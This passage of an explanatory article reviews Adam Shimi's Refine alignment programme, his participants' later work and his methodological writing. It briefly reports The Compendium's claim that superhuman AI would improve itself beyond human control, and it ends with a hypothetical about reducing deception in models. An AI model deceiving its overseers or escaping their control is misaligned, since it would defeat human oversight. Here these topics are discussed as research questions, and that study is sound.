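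The survey is weaker evidence. People who have just received three months of pay and attention tend to speak well of the programme, especially to the person who provided it, and they can only guess what they would have done without it.

The cohort gives even less support to the diagnosis. All five people came through the same channels, had the same mentor and missed the target, so there is no successful participant to compare the others with. The four traits are a plausible summary of what Shimi had seen in good researchers, but Refine did not test them. A test would have required a second cohort with different people or different teaching.

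Shimi's doubt about the target doesn't depend on the cohort, and he could have raised it before the programme started. It also conflicts with his case for productive mistakes. If no single person or team can find all the relevant evidence, the field needs variety even when one team has a promising plan. The better reason for him to stop was that other people had begun training researchers.

### Mentors or originality?

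The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI, 2022) described the main alternative, SERI MATS, as pairing aspiring researchers with established mentors. Its mentors in summer 2022 included Wentworth and Hubinger, so newcomers could work directly with two researchers of the kind Shimi wanted more of. Shimi called this the accelerated PhD model and thought it was good at finding people for existing research agendas but bad at producing new agendas.

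Commenting on the post-mortem, a reader who admired MATS asked whether someone should build a second Refine. Shimi thought that MATS and similar programmes would provide most of its value, except for reaching very different kinds of people, which PIBBSS might do. When he had the idea for Refine, most of these programmes didn't exist or weren't well established, and people outside America had nothing to join in person. He had also given the MATS organisers some of his material on productive mistakes. A participant in the MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended than later versions, which suggests that a mentored programme need not be narrow. Another reader asked how many conceptual researchers earlier MATS cohorts had produced, which we would need to know to judge whether Refine's 0 out of 5 is worse than normal.

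The argument about originality continued in April 2023, when a critic wrote an open letter to the MATS organisers. In the discussion that followed, he rejected Shimi's claim that the field needed far more conceptual approaches. He thought that with little time and few people, the best number was probably five to seven, or even fewer, because a handful of sound approaches used together would cover most of the complexity of human values. He also thought companies were more likely to adopt approaches that already had some momentum. A MATS organiser replied that the organisers weren't trying to maximise originality either, but thought there was some chance that alignment needs a radically new paradigm.

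The critic's number is a guess that depends on the existing approaches being good enough in combination, while Shimi assumes that all of them are missing something important. People who disagree about this will also disagree about what to teach beginners, regardless of what happened at Refine.

Two anonymous authors, one of them a technical safety researcher, were harsher about Conjecture in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They rated most of the company's public research below the average machine-learning conference paper and complained of unclear assumptions, selective evidence and too low a bar for publishing. Their only comment on Refine was that it seemed not to have achieved its goals, but they based this on Shimi's retrospective, so it isn't independent evidence. The research they examined in detail was by other Conjecture staff.

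Their general complaint is still relevant to Shimi's teaching. To learn from mistakes, researchers have to publish ideas that are probably wrong. The critics accepted exploratory work as a start but wanted the authors to state how confident they were and eventually test their claims. Otherwise a mistake goes uncorrected and nobody finds out whether it was productive.

### What the participants did next

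All five went on to publish or announce work in AI safety. In April 2023, Leake's *Orthogonal* announced a new organisation for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. Setting up an organisation to pursue a research programme looks closest to Refine's target. But Leake also wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of the risks, which makes it hard to call the approach radically different.

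In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a way to test whether language models have dangerous knowledge without publishing that knowledge. A hash function turns text into a code that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. An evaluator publishes questions about, say, biological weapons, together with the hashes of the correct answers. Anyone can hash a model's answer and check whether the codes match, but can't read the correct answers directly from the hashes. An attacker could still hash huge numbers of guesses, and Bricman analysed how well the scheme resists this.

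Chin moved towards risk management. In the second week of Refine, Chin had already written a post about treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classified six kinds of catastrophe by features such as whether anyone intends the harm, and traced how each could develop step by step from a hazard.

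Gietelink Oldenziel co-authored *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), which studies networks that learn to predict the output of a process with hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. The researchers plotted these sets of probabilities as points and found the same geometric arrangement in the network's internal activity. Gietelink Oldenziel has since posted announcements for Timaeus, an organisation that applies ideas from mathematics to alignment, and for ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research. The 2026 announcements included a new training course and a fellowship.

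Linsefors went into interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Linsefors's LessWrong posts from June 2025 to July 2026 include several on superposition, where a network packs more features or computations into its neurons than it seems to have room for. In the latest post, Linsefors and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand and found that the number of facts the networks could memorise grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as it does in trained networks.

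Shimi's prediction that most, if not all, of the participants would make relevant contributions has held up much better than the target. On a generous count, Leake's organisation might raise the result against that target from 0 out of 5 to 1 out of 5. It is impossible to tell how much of the participants' later work is due to Refine, because at least two of the five were already in the field when they arrived and nobody tracked the applicants Shimi turned down.

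## What did Shimi work on after Refine?

Shimi's epistemology team at Conjecture published its plan in September 2022, while the Refine cohort was still running. Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux made up the team, which wanted to improve alignment research by studying how researchers produce knowledge. In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) admitted that the team had not yet made clear, even to itself, how this would speed up alignment work. Speed mattered because the team hoped to be useful within 5 to 15 years.

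### Methodological therapy

The team began by interviewing alignment researchers, including Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger, Byrnes and Abram Demski, about what slowed their work. The researchers most often complained about running experiments, followed by formalizing intuitions, combining scattered insights into one picture, and proving theorems.

Shimi asked whether researchers always needed these activities, rather than how to speed them up, because scientists had sometimes managed without them. Einstein worked out relativity without new experiments by reasoning from laws that physicists already knew. Michael Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics, using careful experiments and drawings of lines of force.

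The example about theorems comes from computer science. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, but most complexity theorists believe the two differ. Part of their evidence comes from approximation algorithms, which find solutions close to the best one.

In one problem, the input is a long list of conditions, each of which involves three different yes-or-no variables and holds if at least one of them has the value specified for it. If you set every variable by flipping a coin, a condition fails only when all three values are wrong, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. On average seven eighths of the conditions hold, and a fast algorithm can guarantee that share. Theorists have proved that if a fast algorithm could guarantee any fixed improvement on seven eighths, even if only for lists where every condition can hold at once, P would equal NP. Algorithm designers have reached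 similar thresholds in several other problems and can't pass them. If P did equal NP, it would be a strange coincidence that they keep getting stuck at these thresholds.

Someone who had absorbed the rule that only a proof can show whether a statement is true would overlook this evidence. The team called such a rule a cached methodology, a habit of method that a researcher no longer recognizes as a choice. Bachelard, the philosopher behind the idea of epistemological vigilance, had compared exposing such habits to psychoanalysis, and the team called its own version methodological therapy. The plan was to ask researchers what they were trying to achieve and which habits they were following, then search the history of science for other ways to achieve the same thing.

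Whether an alternative to proof is good enough depends on what the researcher wanted the proof for. Indirect evidence can help a theorist decide which conjectures to build on, but it's a poor substitute for a guarantee that a system will behave safely on every input. The agenda allowed for this, because before replacing a habit the team meant to ask what purpose it served and what harm the change might do.

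### Objections and results

Linda Linsefors, who was taking part in Refine at the time, thought the historical examples didn't support the conclusion, because each involved at least one activity on the list and so could equally show that the list was important. Several had also benefited from the division of labour between experimenters and theorists that is normal in physics.

Shimi replied that the activities were often valuable, but that people easily go from finding one useful to believing that science always requires it. Linsefors, who had first read the post as saying that researchers needed none of the four activities, accepted this. The weaker claim, that they don't need all four, had seemed too obvious to be the point.

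Linsefors then asked why intelligent, curious people would follow cached methodologies at all, and recalled doing a doctorate in physics. Using the supervisor's method was a quick way to start, and the pressure to keep publishing left less time than Linsefors wanted for examining the assumptions behind it. Linsefors concluded that good epistemics depends on not having competing incentives. This is a more serious problem for the agenda than the original objection, because if incentives are the usual cause, a researcher may know which habits need questioning and still lack the time to question them.

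Another commenter warned that a new method would rarely be better in every respect, because the rest of a researcher's work has adapted to the old one. They suggested experimenting on newcomers, who have less to lose. Shimi agreed that replacing methods wholesale was premature and wanted to start by showing researchers their habits and some alternatives. He preferred to work with established researchers because their track records made it easier to judge whether the therapy had helped.

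The team had started a trial with Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the Refine participants when the agenda appeared. Shimi said the interviews had already helped the team organise its own ideas, but the agenda doesn't report a case in which therapy helped a stuck researcher make progress again. Public posts may not show everything that came later, because Conjecture had a policy of withholding research it considered dangerous to spread, as *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* notes.

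### *The Compendium* and a move into policy

In 2024 Shimi published *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti. It is a long online document about the risk of extinction from AI, written for readers with no technical background. *The Compendium* argues that companies are racing towards AI that surpasses humans, and that such AI would rapidly improve itself until nobody could control it. It also argues that current technical safety work is not on course to prevent this, and calls for global governance strong enough to stop the race.

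One reader called it a good overview but found no detailed argument for its central claim, that godlike AI would cause human extinction. The main support was an analogy with humans, who have driven other species extinct through indifference rather than malice. Another reader pointed out that the analogy also supports the opposite conclusion, since people have created nature reserves and are trying to bring back the mammoth. Shimi replied to the first reader that several people, especially technical readers, had found this part too thin, and that the authors were working on better arguments.

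The criticism is fair by Shimi's own standard. In 2021 he criticized Byrnes for using a list of examples to show that something was unavoidable, and *The Compendium* relied largely on one example for a much bigger claim.

Shimi does not seem to have said publicly when or why he left Conjecture. ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded and runs, lists him as a policy researcher. The organisation holds that building superintelligence would put humanity at risk of extinction.

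### From epistemology to methods

Shimi also started a personal blog, at first about epistemology. In one post, *my model of epistemology*, he starts from the facts that the world is complex and that humans are not very clever. People can still build bridges and cook good stews, even though nobody could calculate what every particle in them will do. Shimi's explanation is that the world often has features that let people skip most of the calculation. He calls these features epistemic regularities.

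Shimi took the idea from *Physics Avoidance* (2017), by the philosopher Mark Wilson. Wilson thinks philosophers often overestimate how well scientists can calculate, and overlook how much of science consists of finding ways around calculations that nobody could finish. He calls this physics avoidance.

For example, an engineer can calculate how far a steel beam will bend from its dimensions, its stiffness and the load on it, without tracking the about 10^25 atoms in each kilogram of steel. Wilson calls this a descriptive opportunity, because a few quantities capture most of the variation that matters and people can do the remaining calculation.

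Shimi later renamed the blog For Methods and changed its subject from how people learn about the world to the techniques they use to do difficult things reliably, in crafts and sports as much as in physics. Epistemology now mattered to him only if it helped explain those techniques.

The new name is a reply to Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1975). Feyerabend used the history of science to argue against a single fixed scientific method, and concluded that the only principle defensible in all circumstances was "anything goes". In *A Methodologist's Apology*, Shimi accepts the criticism but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks methods can vary enormously and still work for reasons that a general theory could describe.

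The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Feyerabend was looking for a rule that holds in all circumstances, whereas Shimi wants to know which circumstances each method needs. A rule that depends on circumstances can have exceptions everywhere and still be useful. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can identify the right circumstances before trying the method. History alone can't settle this, because historians already know which methods worked.

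### How a cook avoids the calculation

Shimi's favourite everyday example is cooking. If you have 30 ingredients and can include or leave out each one, there are 2^30 possible combinations, or a little over a billion, before you decide on amounts, cooking times or temperatures. You could never try them all, and predicting the taste of each from its chemistry would be even harder.

An experienced cook gets around this with several regularities:

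- A handful of basic tastes (sour, bitter, sweet, salty and umami) describes much of what matters, so someone whose soup tastes flat can think about acidity and reach for lemon juice or vinegar.
- The important changes are mostly visible. A cook can watch onions soften without knowing what their molecules are doing.
- Familiar combinations of ingredients work in many dishes, so a cook can adapt one instead of searching through a billion.
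- Small differences in quantity rarely ruin anything, so a cook can add a bit, taste it and add more.

That last regularity mostly disappears in baking, where proportions matter much more, so pouring by eye stops working and the same cook needs scales. This illustrates Shimi's general claim that a method works because it exploits some regularity and fails where that regularity is missing.

People often follow good methods without knowing which regularity the methods depend on. Shimi calls this "citrus advice", a term he borrows from Jimmy Koppel, who writes about software engineering. In the 18th century James Lind showed by experiment that citrus cured scurvy, and by the end of the century the Royal Navy was giving its sailors lemon juice. People later swapped lemons for limes without understanding the difference, and polar explorers were still getting scurvy in 1910. Boiling the juice or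 keeping it in copper also ruined it. The advice needed a growing list of exceptions until scientists discovered vitamin C, which explained all of them.

Shimi hopes that a theory of regularities will do the same for advice about methods. It would also fill a gap in methodological therapy. A stuck researcher could learn from the 2022 agenda that Faraday had managed without formal mathematics, but not whether their own problem was enough like Faraday's for the same approach to work.

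### What the account implies for alignment

Shimi uses regularities to explain why very capable people get stuck on alignment. Physicists have some of the most successful methods ever invented, but they usually fail when they turn to complex problems such as medicine, social science or alignment. He thinks they fail because their methods rely on regularities that are common in physics but missing from those problems, and that how clever they are has little to do with it.

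In the epistemology post's examples from physics, measuring a gas doesn't change the laws that gases obey, and a new theory of electrons doesn't affect electrons. But economic policies do change the economy, and people who learn a psychological theory may start to follow it or defy it. *A Methodologist's Apology* doesn't list the regularities that alignment lacks. The closest thing to a list is the six assumptions Shimi warned about in 2022, such as the assumption that researchers can safely try again after a failure. The later theory mostly restates that warning in more general terms.

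It does add one hopeful point, which is that people can sometimes build a missing regularity into a system they control. For instance, designers of programming languages restrict what programmers may write so that automatic tools can check a program without running it. AI systems are also built by people, so engineers could in principle accept restrictions on them to make them easier to check. Shimi makes the point about design in general and doesn't work it out for AI. In practice, it would be difficult to apply because modern AI gets much of its ability from training, which gives engineers far less control over the details than a language designer has.

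### Has alignment made "next to no progress"?

In *A Methodologist's Apology*, Shimi lists alignment among humanity's great failures, along with nutrition and decaying institutions. He says, without giving evidence, that alignment has made "next to no progress in ten years".

The remark is too strong as a description of the research. Shimi's first problem, goal-directedness, is a counterexample, since MacDermott, Fox and colleagues found a way to measure a version of it three years after his attempts failed. Researchers can now do some of the direct tinkering that he thought impossible in 2021. Linsefors and colleagues needed some understanding of how networks store facts before they could set a network's weights by hand.

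The remark is easier to defend if progress means getting closer to controlling systems more capable than people. The goal-directedness measure works only if someone supplies the candidate goals, the hand-built networks are tiny, and fixes that work on current models may fail on stronger ones.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. Few people who considered alignment solved would give a figure that high. At least half of the respondents thought humanity would probably avoid both outcomes, though possibly for reasons unrelated to alignment research, such as confidence in governments.

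The remark also shows how far Shimi had moved towards Yudkowsky's pessimism since their dispute in 2021. Regularities could explain why a field stagnates but can't show that it has stagnated. A field can look stuck because its methods don't fit the problem or because they need more time.

### Can the theory predict anything?

A theory like this can easily become circular if people infer whether the regularity was there from whether the method worked. To avoid this, someone has to identify the regularity independently and predict what will happen.

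Shimi's most detailed case study so far is about reconstructing family trees. Biologists do this for species, linguists for languages, and textual critics for manuscripts that scribes copied from one another. All three compare surviving descendants to find features inherited from a common ancestor. Statistical methods work well in biology but have been less successful in the other two fields. In *variations on tree reconstruction*, Shimi attributes this difference to how often similarities arise in ways other than inheritance. For example, if two scribes independently make the same mistake, a program may wrongly conclude that both copied it from the same manuscript.

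This explanation is plausible, but scholars already knew where the statistics worked. Shimi would have made a prediction if he had measured how common such coincidences were in another field and forecast how the method would do there before anyone tried it.

Linguistics provides a good example of a successful prediction. In the late 19th century, Ferdinand de Saussure and others noticed patterns in the Indo-European languages and inferred that their common ancestor had contained sounds missing from every language then known. Most scholars regarded this as speculation until the discovery of Hittite, which preserved evidence of the sounds. Shimi tells this story himself, but the prediction came from the linguists' method, and his theory explains afterwards why such a method could succeed.

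His one general forecast is that methods from physics will fail by default in other fields. People can test this, but it doesn't tell them which methods will be the exceptions. It can also mislead, because you can't tell whether a regularity is missing until you know at what level to look for it. Physicists can usually expect a simple function to relate two quantities, and Shimi says this expectation fails for modern neural networks because they compute functions with billions of parameters. Yet Linsefors and colleagues found a very simple relation in these networks, where doubling a network's size roughly doubles the number of facts it can memorise. Similarly, the atoms in Wilson's steel beam have a hopelessly complicated arrangement, but the beam bends according to a simple rule.

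Shimi says he is far from a full theory. He thinks the biggest gap in his account is the lack of a detailed list of known regularities. He has tried several times to write one, but usually gave up because the task was so large. A single well-chosen case might be more useful than the list. Suppose researchers find a change in training that reduces deception in small models and want to know whether it will work in a larger one. They need a specific regularity, that the effect changes smoothly with model size. They could measure the effect at several sizes, state in advance whether it is smooth enough to extrapolate, and then train the larger model to check.
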